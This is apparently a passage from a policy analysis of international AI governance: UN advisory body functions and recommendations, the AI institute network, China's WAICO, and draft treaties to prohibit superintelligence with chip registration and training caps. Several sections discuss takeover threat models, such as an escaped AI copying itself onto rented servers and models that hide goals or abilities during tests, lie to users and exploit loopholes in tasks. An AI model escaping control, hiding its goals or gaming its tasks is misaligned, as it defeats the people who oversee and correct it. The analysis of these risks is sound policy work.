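| Misuse | Helps under conditions: developers must use the safeguards and keep the weights private | Helps under conditions: stronger against cyberattacks than against pathogens |
| Accident | Helps under conditions: operators must adopt the more reliable systems | Helps under conditions: it must detect failures early, and operators must respond |
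| Sudden takeover | Helps under conditions: a working method must exist before the dangerous system does | Helps under conditions: its own systems must be aligned, capable and already in place |
| Gradual loss of control | Does not address | Does not address |
| Conflict among AI actors | Does not address | Helps under conditions: rivals must trust the coalition or accept limits on military AI |

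The Safety Project would be most useful against a sudden takeover. Scientific assessment and standards are both limited in that scenario because there is no method for detecting or correcting hidden goals. If the Project found a way to detect hidden goals, inspectors could use it to check AI systems. Once a system had escaped, the Project could only give advice.

The Collaborative could in principle act during a takeover. Its defensive systems might block an escaped AI system within minutes, whereas a governing board needs days to meet. The owners of the threatened networks would have to install these defences beforehand, and the Collaborative's AI would have to be at least as capable as the escaped system. The Collaborative might also build the misaligned system itself. Another frontier developer is another place where this could happen, so the plan makes sense only if the Collaborative's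 safety work is better than that of the companies it buys from.

Neither body would prevent a gradual loss of control. More reliable AI makes it more attractive to hand decisions over to it, and the Collaborative would bring AI to countries that still rely on human judgement. The Safety Project might make conflict less likely by reducing false alarms like the one in Critch's story, but military developers are unlikely to open their systems to an international laboratory.

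### The network of national AI institutes

In 2023, Ho and colleagues thought two early plans might grow into multilateral research efforts, a British Foundation Model Taskforce and an American proposal for a Multilateral AI Research Institute. The British taskforce became what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), a national body. It cooperates with its counterparts abroad through a network that governments established in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

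The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network, which abbreviates its name as NAAIMES, describes the change as a new focus on the science behind AI evaluations (NAAIMES, 2026).

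Its members have tested models together. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led an exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages, described in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The same three countries led a test of AI agents, which are systems that plan a course of action and use tools to carry it out. That test covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Both exercises aimed to develop better shared testing methods and did not certify particular products as safe.

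The main joint result so far is the network's first guidance on best practice, from July 2026. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it advises outside evaluators on choosing suitable tests, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping proper records. Drawing out abilities matters for misuse, because a careless tester may conclude that a model cannot help an attacker when a better prompt would have shown that it can. The members plan further guidance, particularly on agents. They have not settled how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and surroundings, as opposed to the model alone.

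This cooperation covers measurement, which is only one part of what the Safety Project would do. Better tests can reveal that a model is dangerous, but making it safe is a separate research problem. The members also keep their national aims. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, said in February that its AI centre would continue to advocate for US interests in the network's discussions.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

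China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai, is closer to the Collaborative. By November its founding members had increased from 29 to 38 and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, sets out the six functions in the agreement:

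1. Match supply and demand for AI among member states.
2. Increase cooperation on building countries' capacity to use AI.
3. Coordinate development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and share best practices.
4. Strengthen scientific and technical cooperation and encourage a joint open-source ecosystem.
5. Promote global AI governance in line with the UN process.
6. Cooperate with other international organisations.

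The organisation deals only with civilian AI. Its stated purposes include addressing AI risks together, but the list gives it no inspectors, no power to restrict a model and no explicit safety research task. Another Xinhua report, *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026), describes it as a platform for exchange that will not place unnecessary limits on members' AI development. The organisation's priorities are training, technical cooperation and access for developing countries.

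Member states will pay annual contributions, and companies, individuals and other governments may donate if the organisation's Council approves. The Council decides by consensus or, if it cannot reach one, by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Magliveras worries that the low threshold for starting work could leave a handful of states in charge. With three members, two would be a quorum.

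The experts whom CEIAS, a think tank in Bratislava, consulted disagree about what the organisation is for. Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 sees it as a venue for making Chinese approaches to AI governance seem normal. Blablová thinks that, on the evidence so far, it mostly groups together projects that China already runs with individual countries, and that people may be wrong to treat it mainly as a rule-making body. In Blablová's view, it appeals to those countries because of the AI capabilities it could offer them. The economist Alicia García Herrero sees it as part of a Chinese strategy to make downloadable models the global default.

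WAICO's six functions mainly assume a future in which poorer countries miss out on AI. Training could help these countries avoid accidents, and shared standards could help more if members choose strict ones. The organisation offers less protection against misuse, because an open-source ecosystem gives more people models whose safeguards they can remove. Blablová notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to manipulate into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones, and suggests that WAICO could help by encouraging more rigorous safety testing. Kenya belongs to the network of AI institutes and has signed the WAICO agreement, so it could bring the network's testing guidance to WAICO.

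## The UN advisory body's functions of 2023 and recommendations of 2024

Three of the seven recommendations that the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI made in September 2024 concern training and access for poorer countries, which are also WAICO's priorities. Nine months earlier, the body had published a broader list of functions that included enforcement, verification and "off-switches" for emergencies, but none of these became a recommendation. The body had 39 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society in 33 countries, who served in a personal capacity.

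### Fifteen subfunctions and a timetable

The UN AI Advisory Body published its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in December 2023. The body's members wanted to decide what work the world needed before choosing institutions, and left open whether one institution or a network would do it. They studied organisations such as the IAEA, ICAO and the IPCC, and looked for gaps in nine existing initiatives, including the EU's AI Act and China's rules for AI services. They identified seven functions, divided them into 15 subfunctions, and estimated how long each would take to set up.

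| Time needed | Subfunctions |
|---|---|
| 6–12 months | Scientific assessment; horizon scanning; risk classification; inclusive participation; convening and international learning; international coordination |
| 12–24 months | Access to benefits; capacity building; joint research and development; policy harmonisation; standard setting |
| 24–36 months | Norm elaboration (negotiating binding or voluntary agreements) |
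| 36 months | Enforcement; stabilisation and response; monitoring and verification |

The three subfunctions at 36 months would do the most to stop a dangerous system or developer. Enforcement consists of mutual reassurance, ways to share information without exposing secrets, dispute resolution and liability rules, with no mention of penalties. Monitoring and verification would check that countries and companies design and use AI in line with international law. For stabilisation and response, governments would jointly maintain an emergency capacity with "off-switches and other stabilization measures".

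The members did not explain the off-switches. A switch might cut power to a data centre, disable chips remotely or stop one company's model, but each would work only if the dangerous system were running where the switch could reach it. Cutting power to a data centre would not stop the system in the earlier takeover example, which copied itself onto rented servers abroad over a weekend, unless every country with a copy also had a switch and used it.

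The UN AI Advisory Body justified the emergency function by warning that AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, help attackers damage critical infrastructure, and power autonomous weapons. It also warned that bots could disrupt markets and public institutions, and wrote that it could not rule out a "rogue AI" escaping control and posing still larger risks. The function therefore responds to three of the five scenarios: misuse, sudden takeover and, through autonomous weapons, conflict among AI actors.

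The members suggested as a model the way central banks protect the whole financial system rather than individual banks. Countries could report AI incidents much as they report nuclear safety problems to the IAEA and disease outbreaks to the World Health Organization. The members acknowledged that experts disagreed about how to assess the risks, but they cited the precautionary principle in environmental policy to argue that uncertainty should not paralyse governance.

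### From seven functions to seven recommendations

The UN AI Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommends a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a standards exchange, a capacity development network, a global fund, a framework for AI training data and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. These seven recommendations do not match the seven functions of 2023 one to one.

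| Function in 2023 | What became of it in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Assess AI's future directions and implications | Scientific panel with an annual report |
| Make national rules compatible under a UN framework | Policy dialogue twice a year |
| Develop and harmonise standards and safety frameworks | Standards exchange |
| Facilitate AI's use for economic and social benefit | Capacity network and fund, but no liability rules |
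| Cooperate on talent, computing power, data and open-source models | Capacity network, fund and data framework |
| Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency response | Voluntary sharing of incidents at the policy dialogue |
| Ensure compliance and accountability | Left to a possible future agency |

The AI office has no counterpart among the seven functions. It is closest to the subfunction of international coordination, because it would mainly support the other six recommendations and keep UN agencies working together.

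Of the 2023 functions, scientific assessment carried over most fully into the 2024 recommendations, but it lost some of its practical value. In 2023 the members wanted expert findings about every six months, arrangements with companies for access to information, and a risk scale for existing and upcoming models that ran from "untenable" to low. The 2024 panel would report once a year, with extra reports when new risks appeared. Its proposed mandate includes neither the access arrangements nor the risk scale, from which governments could have learned that a particular model was too dangerous to release.

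The plan for compatible rules also shrank, from a global framework in 2023, possibly backed by an international agreement, to a forum for sharing good practice in 2024. The standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards and identify gaps. For the time being, the UN AI Advisory Body wanted the UN only to provide a forum for discussing and agreeing on standards, though an eventual agency might use formal safety standards for verification. The proposals on access to AI, by contrast, expanded to include a data framework, which responds to feedback that the interim report had paid too little attention to data.

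Emergency response shrank most. The policy dialogue's third task is to let governments "share voluntarily" significant AI incidents that stretched or exceeded their agencies' capacity to respond. Suppose attackers use AI to disable a country's hospital computers in March, and its cybersecurity agency cannot cope. The government could describe the attack at the next session, perhaps in September, which might help other countries protect their hospitals from a similar attack. Sharing could also help prevent repeat accidents. But it would not bring help to the hospitals in March, and an embarrassed government could choose not to report the attack.

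### An agency for later

The UN AI Advisory Body left the harder functions open. In "Reflections on institutional models", at the end of the final report, its members described consulting people who expected boundless opportunities and others who feared division, unemployment or even extinction. The members did not know who was right, so they concentrated on near-term opportunities and risks and proposed a network with light support. They wrote in this chapter that such calculations "will change" if the risks become more acute, but in the executive summary they wrote "may change".

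A passage headed "An international AI agency?" then describes what governments might need if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. The agency could:

- develop safety standards and norms
- monitor systems that might threaten international peace or cause grave human rights violations
- receive and investigate reports of incidents and misuse
- verify that countries keep their obligations
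- coordinate emergency responses and remedies for harm
- promote cooperation on peaceful uses of AI

This list includes most of what the seven recommendations omit, but not the off-switches. The members suggested three possible thresholds for considering such an agency: the prospect of uncontrollable or uncontainable AI, the use of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. In the meantime, experts would keep a "watching brief", and the scientific panel could commission research on the question. Governments would decide whether to begin creating the agency.

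The thresholds are loosely defined. A government could argue that the 2026 breach by OpenAI's agents, the subject of the UN panel's first thematic brief, already met the threshold of a prospect of uncontrollable AI. Another could reply that one breach during a test falls well short of it. Nobody has the job of settling such a dispute, since the panel does not recommend policy.

The final report also leaves most military AI outside its recommendations, and the AI office would focus on civilian applications. A treaty on autonomous weapons had the support of 120 member states at the time. In a separate box, the members urged governments to finish negotiating it by 2026 and to prohibit systems that select and attack targets on their own. None of the seven recommendations would carry out this advice.

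The grades below assume that governments adopt each whole list and give the bodies the staff, money and access they need.

| Scenario | Seven functions of 2023 | Seven recommendations of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Helps under conditions: the emergency team must have authority in the affected countries | Helps under conditions: governments must act on the panel's warnings themselves |
| Accident | Covers most accidents | Helps under conditions: operators must choose to follow the standards |
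| Sudden takeover | Helps under conditions: off-switches must exist beforehand and reach every copy | Helps under conditions: warnings must lead governments to act before the escape |
| Gradual loss of control | Does not address | Does not address |
| Conflict among AI actors | Helps under conditions: rivals must accept checks on military systems | Does not address |

### What 348 experts feared in 2024

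Between its two reports, the UN AI Advisory Body commissioned a survey of 348 AI experts from 68 countries. In May 2024, the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy asked them to rate their concern that each of 14 kinds of harm would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. The body's final report includes some of the results.

| Harm | Concerned or very concerned |
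|---|---|
| Damage to the integrity of information | 78% |
| States' use of AI in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from concentrated control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors | 72% |
| Unintended autonomous actions, including loss of human control | 42% |
| Unintended interactions among several AI systems | 38% |

The experts were much more worried about people using AI badly than about AI acting on its own. This fits the final report's near-term focus but does not support its neglect of military AI, because armed conflict ranked second among the 14 harms. Experts outside the UN's Western group of countries were more concerned about unintended autonomous actions than those inside it (an average of 3.28 against 2.95 on a five-point scale), so concern about loss of control was not limited to rich countries.

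The survey covered only the 18 months to November 2025, so an expert who feared a takeover in 2030 could honestly have answered "not concerned". The organisers also invited people from the networks of the envoy's office and the advisory body, and then through referrals, so the respondents were not a random sample of AI experts. Above all, the survey's horizon was half the 36 months that the advisers thought it would take to build an emergency capacity. Deciding in 2024 whether to start building one required a judgement about risks from 2027 onwards, which the survey did not cover.

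### Why the harder functions dropped out

The mandate explains little of the change, because the same terms of reference applied in December 2023, when the members listed enforcement and off-switches. Under those terms, set by the Secretary-General, the second report might recommend the functions, form and timelines of a new international agency. The members also had to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect the prerogatives of governments, regions and industry.

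The two reports differ partly because they answer different questions. The interim report sets out what a complete system of AI governance would need, and the advisory body said it was not yet proposing institutions. In 2024 its members considered what governments could realistically achieve within a year. An institution that can start within a year will not have inspectors, because governments would first have to negotiate the inspectors' powers.

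According to the press release *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), the UN AI Advisory Body's consultations involved more than 2,000 participants. Respondents largely agreed that the world needed the functions proposed in the interim report. But the feedback on monitoring, enforcement and emergency response was that governments would first need treaty obligations, and that nobody had yet made the case for such powers over AI as a technology. The body's members also found that governments had little appetite for an expensive new organisation. Some international and civil society organisations, however, asked for an entity with "muscle and teeth".

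The United States objected in detail. Its response, which accompanies the UN AI Advisory Body's interim report on the Digital Watch website, called any new processes, panels, funds or partnerships premature. The American government gave four main reasons:

1. Researchers disagreed even about what counts as evidence, so a panel like the IPCC would express the intuitions of whichever experts the UN selected.
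2. Existing forums could discuss how to make countries' rules compatible.
3. Established organisations should continue to write AI standards, with private companies in the lead.
4. UN agencies already helped countries build capacity, so the advisory body should study their work before proposing a fund.

The American officials preferred to use existing agencies for AI in their own fields, such as the Food and Agriculture Organization for food security.

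American pressure cannot fully explain the final list, because the members recommended a panel, a dialogue and a fund despite these objections. They moved closer to the American position on standards, where they wanted the UN to bring existing organisations together without adding standards of its own. The members did drop emergency response and enforcement, but none of the four reasons concerns those functions.

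Feasibility fits the pattern better. Governments can create a panel or a dialogue with one General Assembly resolution, without changing any laws or admitting inspectors. An off-switch works only if states or companies let others shut down their systems. The functions that survived are almost exactly those that governments could accept without giving up anything except money for the fund.

### What governments have built since

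The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in a single resolution in August 2025, eleven months after the final report. The advisory body had suggested holding the dialogue twice a year, but governments agreed to hold it once a year.

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The advisory body had found that 118 countries belonged to none of the seven main AI initiatives outside the UN, so this was a gain in representation. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

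The Dialogue has broad official purposes, which CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* lists as international cooperation, the exchange of best practices, sustainable development and the closing of digital divides. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reported before the meeting that safety would be one of four themes for discussion. The others included AI's social and economic effects and help for countries with little access to the technology. Recurring subjects in the co-chairs' summary included infrastructure, human rights and the protection of children.

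The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) finds no consensus among governments and companies on the risks, the necessary safeguards or who should set them. Finlay (2026) is more hopeful, arguing in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* that the roadmap for dealing with the risks already exists. If so, the main thing missing is someone with the authority to follow it.

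The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), they must hold consultations among governments to agree on priority areas for international AI governance, a more demanding task than their predecessors had. The result will inform a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which UN members committed themselves to the panel and the Dialogue. The first co-chairs reported that views still differed on the "institutional forms" of AI governance, so governments have not settled whether to create an agency. Governments that want emergency powers can use the review as a deadline for proposing them.

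The Secretariat already does some of the work that the advisers wanted from an AI office. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies lists the panel and the Dialogue under AI governance on its website, including on its page for *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*. It also handles digital public infrastructure and the Global Digital Compact.

Funding is a harder problem. The UN AI Advisory Body estimated that closing the worst gaps in AI capacity would take 350 million to 1 billion dollars a year, including donated services and equipment. That is less than 1 per cent of private investment in AI in 2023, but large by the standards of similar UN funds. The Joint SDG Fund, which supports the UN's development goals, raised 57.7 million dollars from about 16 donors in 2023, and private companies had given it a total of 83,155 dollars since 2017. At the first Dialogue, the South Centre, an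 organisation of developing countries, was still calling for financing to back governments' commitments (*SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026*, 2026).

### Whether starting light was wise

The best argument for the UN AI Advisory Body's choice is that governments adopted part of it. A plan with inspectors and off-switches would have needed a treaty, and in 2024 few governments wanted even a new organisation. They might have negotiated for years and ended up with neither an agency nor a panel. The body also expected regular meetings to build relationships and lines of communication for times of crisis. Diplomats who already know one another's views on AI incidents can negotiate an emergency agreement faster than strangers.

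A light body may also grow. The members pointed to the Financial Action Task Force, which has no treaty but has expanded from money laundering to terrorist finance. The American argument about evidence also has some force for the harder functions, because inspectors need a test to apply and nobody in 2024 could reliably tell whether a system was hiding its goals. An agency founded then might have used up its authority on checks that missed the worst danger.

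The case against this approach begins with the members' own warning that AI is so fast and opaque that governments may act too late if they wait until they can see a threat. The members proposed continued scientific assessment and dialogue so that the world would not be surprised. But a government that sees a takeover coming and cannot stop it is little better off than one taken by surprise, so assessment helps only if it gives governments enough time to build the powers they lack.

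Rules can take a long time to harden. The members cited chemical weapons as a precedent, from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. That process took 94 years, during which armies used poison gas on a large scale in the First World War. Biologists acted faster on gene-splicing in 1975, when they essentially prohibited experiments that laboratories could not reliably contain. But the scientists doing that research wanted the limits, while AI companies racing one another have less reason to stop.

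The interim report allowed 6 to 12 months for scientific assessment and horizon scanning, which were among the lighter functions. The scientific panel published its first report in July 2026, 31 months after the interim report. If the functions scheduled for 36 months overran in the same proportion, they would take almost eight years. That estimate shows how long the delay could be, but it may be too high, because the panel's delay was mostly political and a frightening incident might speed up the politics.

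On balance, starting with a limited set of functions was defensible, because the panel and the Dialogue are useful and a stronger body was probably not achievable. Leaving the harder functions without a start date was a worse decision. Governments could have begun negotiating the emergency powers at the same time, accepting that the talks might take years.

### Thirty-six months of AI progress

The 36 months, counted from the interim report, end in December 2026. Governments have built no international emergency capacity under the UN plan, so the 36 months would start over with a new effort.

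METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes a measure that gives a rough idea of how far AI might advance in that time. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. If the trend continued:

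36 months ÷ 3.6 months = 10 doublings, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024

The best public models have completed tasks that would take a person up to 27 hours. A thousandfold increase would bring them to about 27,600 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work by one person. If governments started building an emergency team in response to today's systems, developers would have systems that could carry out projects of that size by the time the team was ready.

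The result depends heavily on the trend. Over 36 months, a doubling every six months would give a 64-fold increase, while a doubling every year would give an eightfold increase. Nobody has observed AI at lengths anywhere near 14 years. Progress may slow if computing power, money or good training tasks run short, or accelerate if AI takes over more of the research.

The figure also does not measure danger. A system that can finish tasks a thousand times longer is not a thousand times more likely to escape or to help a terrorist. The tasks mostly concern software and have checkable answers, while a takeover would also require the system to deceive people and acquire resources while others try to stop it. A success rate of one half might be enough for a hacker who can try again, but it would be a poor basis for a plan that fails if the system is caught once.

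The example shows a weakness in waiting for a threshold. Suppose governments agree in 2028 that uncontrollable AI is a real prospect, and the emergency function then takes 36 months to set up, as the advisers estimated. The team would be ready in 2031. Even if the length of tasks AI can handle doubled only once a year, AI would by then handle tasks eight times longer than those that had alarmed governments. To be ready in time, governments would have to recognise the danger three years before it arrived.

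Governments could shorten the wait for emergency powers by preparing them before deciding whether to use them. Treaty negotiators could define the powers, choose who holds them and have engineers test the off-switches, but the powers would take effect only when a named body declared that a threshold had been passed. Neither UN report proposes this. Governments would have to agree in advance on who could make that declaration, and the United States and China would have to accept that it might concern one of their own companies.

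## Agreements to prohibit superintelligence

The UN's advisers would have waited for signs of uncontrollable AI before considering a stronger agency. Other authors argue that such signs would come too late. The catastrophe they describe is a superintelligent system that people could not stop, and they want governments to prevent anyone from building one until researchers know how to control it.

### From an inspected industry to a single project

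*Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), by OpenAI's leaders Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, made a milder proposal. An international authority would oversee every project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict deployment. Developers of smaller models would need no licence. The leading companies would also coordinate, either by joining a project set up by governments or by agreeing to limit how fast AI's abilities grow each year.

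The three opposed a ban. They expected enormous benefits from superintelligence and noted that it was becoming cheaper to build. They wrote that stopping it would take something like "a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. But they described making superintelligence safe as an open research problem. Until someone solved it, their proposed authority would have no adequate standard to test against, and its inspectors could only stop a project or let it continue.

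*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes one institution that would be the world's only developer of advanced AI. Its member states would prohibit all other training runs above about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Cloud companies, which already track the size of their customers' jobs, would block the forbidden runs. Members would also keep a directory of AI chips and restrict exports to non-member states.

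The consortium's scientists would work in a guarded facility cut off from the internet, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. They would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and look for designs they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly build more capable models. Otherwise, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific and medical results. Miotti and Wasil paired the consortium with a worldwide cap on computing power in *Taking control* (2023) and drafted legal text for the cap in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*.

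A monopoly would remove most of the pressure to race, since the consortium would have no lawful rival. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a single centre might make slower progress on safety than many independent groups, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise. They also warn that some safety research is dangerous to publish. For example, a technique that gets the same ability out of a smaller model could make the largest models much more capable. The consortium could itself build a misaligned system, so the plan depends on its scientists stopping when they cannot prove a design safe.

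### A draft treaty in fifteen articles

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text with commentary. It defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other countries could later join, and a technical body would do the daily work.

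| Function | Main rules |
|---|---|
| Chip registration | Within 120 days, states move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) to declared sites. They update the register every 90 days. |
| Monitoring of chip factories | Inspectors track each new AI chip until someone installs it at a declared site. Factories that inspectors cannot monitor stop making AI chips. |
| Training caps | Nobody trains a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or trains an existing model further with more than 10²³. Runs above 10²² need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. |
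| Inspection | Inspectors continuously check how declared sites use their chips. They can enter a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's decision, up to 20 times a year in each country. |
| Limits on research | States ban or supervise research that would make general AI more capable, training cheaper or AI chips more efficient. |
| Decisions on breaches | An accused state acknowledges a complaint within 36 hours and explains itself within five days. The council then decides. |
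| Enforcement | States can impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use cyberattacks or military force against the sites. |

The limit of 16 chips follows from the training caps. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, and few individuals own that many. Running at half their top speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second:

10²² operations ÷ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ per second ≈ 7.3 days

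10²⁴ operations ÷ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ per second ≈ 2 years

A small group with an unregistered cluster could train a minor model in a week, but would need two years to train one at the prohibited level.

The caps are lower than the amount of computing used to train many existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues set the caps low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because better methods keep increasing what a given amount of computing can achieve. People could still run existing models, many of which anyone can download. The technical body could also allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

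A state could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters first. After leaving, it could still face an attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps these rules and describes a gradual route to them. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips within their own borders. They would then open secure lines between senior officials, notify each other of major training runs, and finally negotiate limits that both could verify.

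### Campaigns and rival plans

Public support for a ban has grown since 2023. Scher and colleagues cite an October 2025 statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and there is strong public support for it. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by the campaign group ControlAI, begins with national laws and institutions meant to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. International institutions would then keep these controls from collapsing under rivalry between states, and scientists would use the time to learn how to build powerful AI that people can control.

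*Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, gives an example of a training cap at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MIRI's figure. The US government would begin by asking companies to stop larger runs, and would warn other countries that it might lift the pause if they did not take similar steps.

The newest plan is Plan A, from July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen. Both worked on *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario that US Vice President JD Vance read. Plan A would slow AI development without stopping it. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China would prohibit the sudden acceleration that could follow if AI took over AI research, so that superintelligence would arrive around 2040 instead of within a few years.

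Plan A and the MIRI draft differ on secrecy. Under Plan A, the data centres that do frontier research would publish their methods, and governments would review the work, object to what alarmed them, and negotiate bans. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this the main way Plan A's rules would come about. Under the MIRI draft, states would forbid scientists to publish or teach prohibited research. Openness would let safety researchers everywhere study the newest systems and would make cheating harder to hide. It would also spread the methods that make training cheaper, so openness is safe only while inspectors know where almost all the chips are.

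### Whether prevention has to come first

The case for prohibition assumes that a takeover could be too fast and too final for anyone to correct, that dangerous training needs many chips that inspectors can find, and that the major powers will join and enforce the rules.

Scher and colleagues fear rapid progress because AI may automate AI research. Each generation of systems would then help to build the next, and could far exceed human ability within months or a few years. They doubt that developers will learn to align such systems in time, because today's models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite developers' efforts. This behaviour is good evidence that training does not reliably produce what developers intend, but weaker evidence that a more capable system would seize power, which nobody has observed.

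The argument does not require certainty. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents who had published at top AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. No regulator would accept a power station with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. But a risk of that size justifies a particular ban only if the ban would reduce it, which depends on the other two premises.

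Governments could instead watch frontier AI closely and stop it when it became dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty of this kind, with oversight above a threshold of computing power and the authority to pause development. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably tell when a model is about to become dangerous, and that once a dangerous model exists, governments must control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains one. Their reply is strong if models can hide their abilities or goals during tests. Trends such as the one METR measures give some warning that abilities are growing, but they do not show at what point a takeover becomes possible.

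Prohibition would also give earlier warning than any test of a finished model, because inspectors would look for the chips a developer must collect before a dangerous system exists.

### Whether inspectors could find dangerous training

Computing power is easier to find than software because few companies can produce it. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print them. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Enforcing a limit of 16 chips would therefore depend on sales records, police work and whistleblowers.

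Cheaper training is the main long-term threat to this approach. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year:

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81

After four years, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take about 1.2 × 10²², which 16 chips could perform in about nine days. Governments would have to monitor ever smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. A single invention can also make the number of operations fall faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, provided about two years' worth of progress on its own.

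MIRI proposes limits on research to slow the decline in training costs. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers and that about 70,000 people attend the top conferences, so governments could interview many of them, track where they work and place auditors in sensitive organisations. American law provides a precedent by treating some nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment someone creates it, although the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers could work unnoticed on an entirely different approach to AI. The limits would probably slow the decline in training costs but not end it.

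A newer problem is that AI systems can do research themselves. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance the field much, so inspectors mainly had to check that chips were not training new ones. METR's measurements show that models have advanced a long way since then, so inspectors would now also have to check what the permitted models were doing, which Scher and colleagues warned could become very expensive or even impossible. Aguirre's example also limits the computing speed for running AI to 10²⁰ operations per second, but that is roughly the output of 100,000 H100s and would probably be enough to run a large automated research team.

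Inspectors could also miss undeclared projects, and the plans differ in how many hidden chips they can tolerate. Under Plan A, American auditors would be able to account for at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips, and Chinese auditors for almost all of America's, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. If a country owned the equivalent of two million H100s, the missing 1.5 per cent would be 30,000. At the speed assumed above, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in about nine hours. A hidden project using them might still lag far behind the monitored ones. That lag could be enough of a safeguard for a plan that aims to manage a race, but not for a treaty that fails if anyone builds superintelligence.

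### Whether the United States and China would sign and enforce

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, which would require both governments. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the ban elsewhere, the next developer might catch up within a couple of years.

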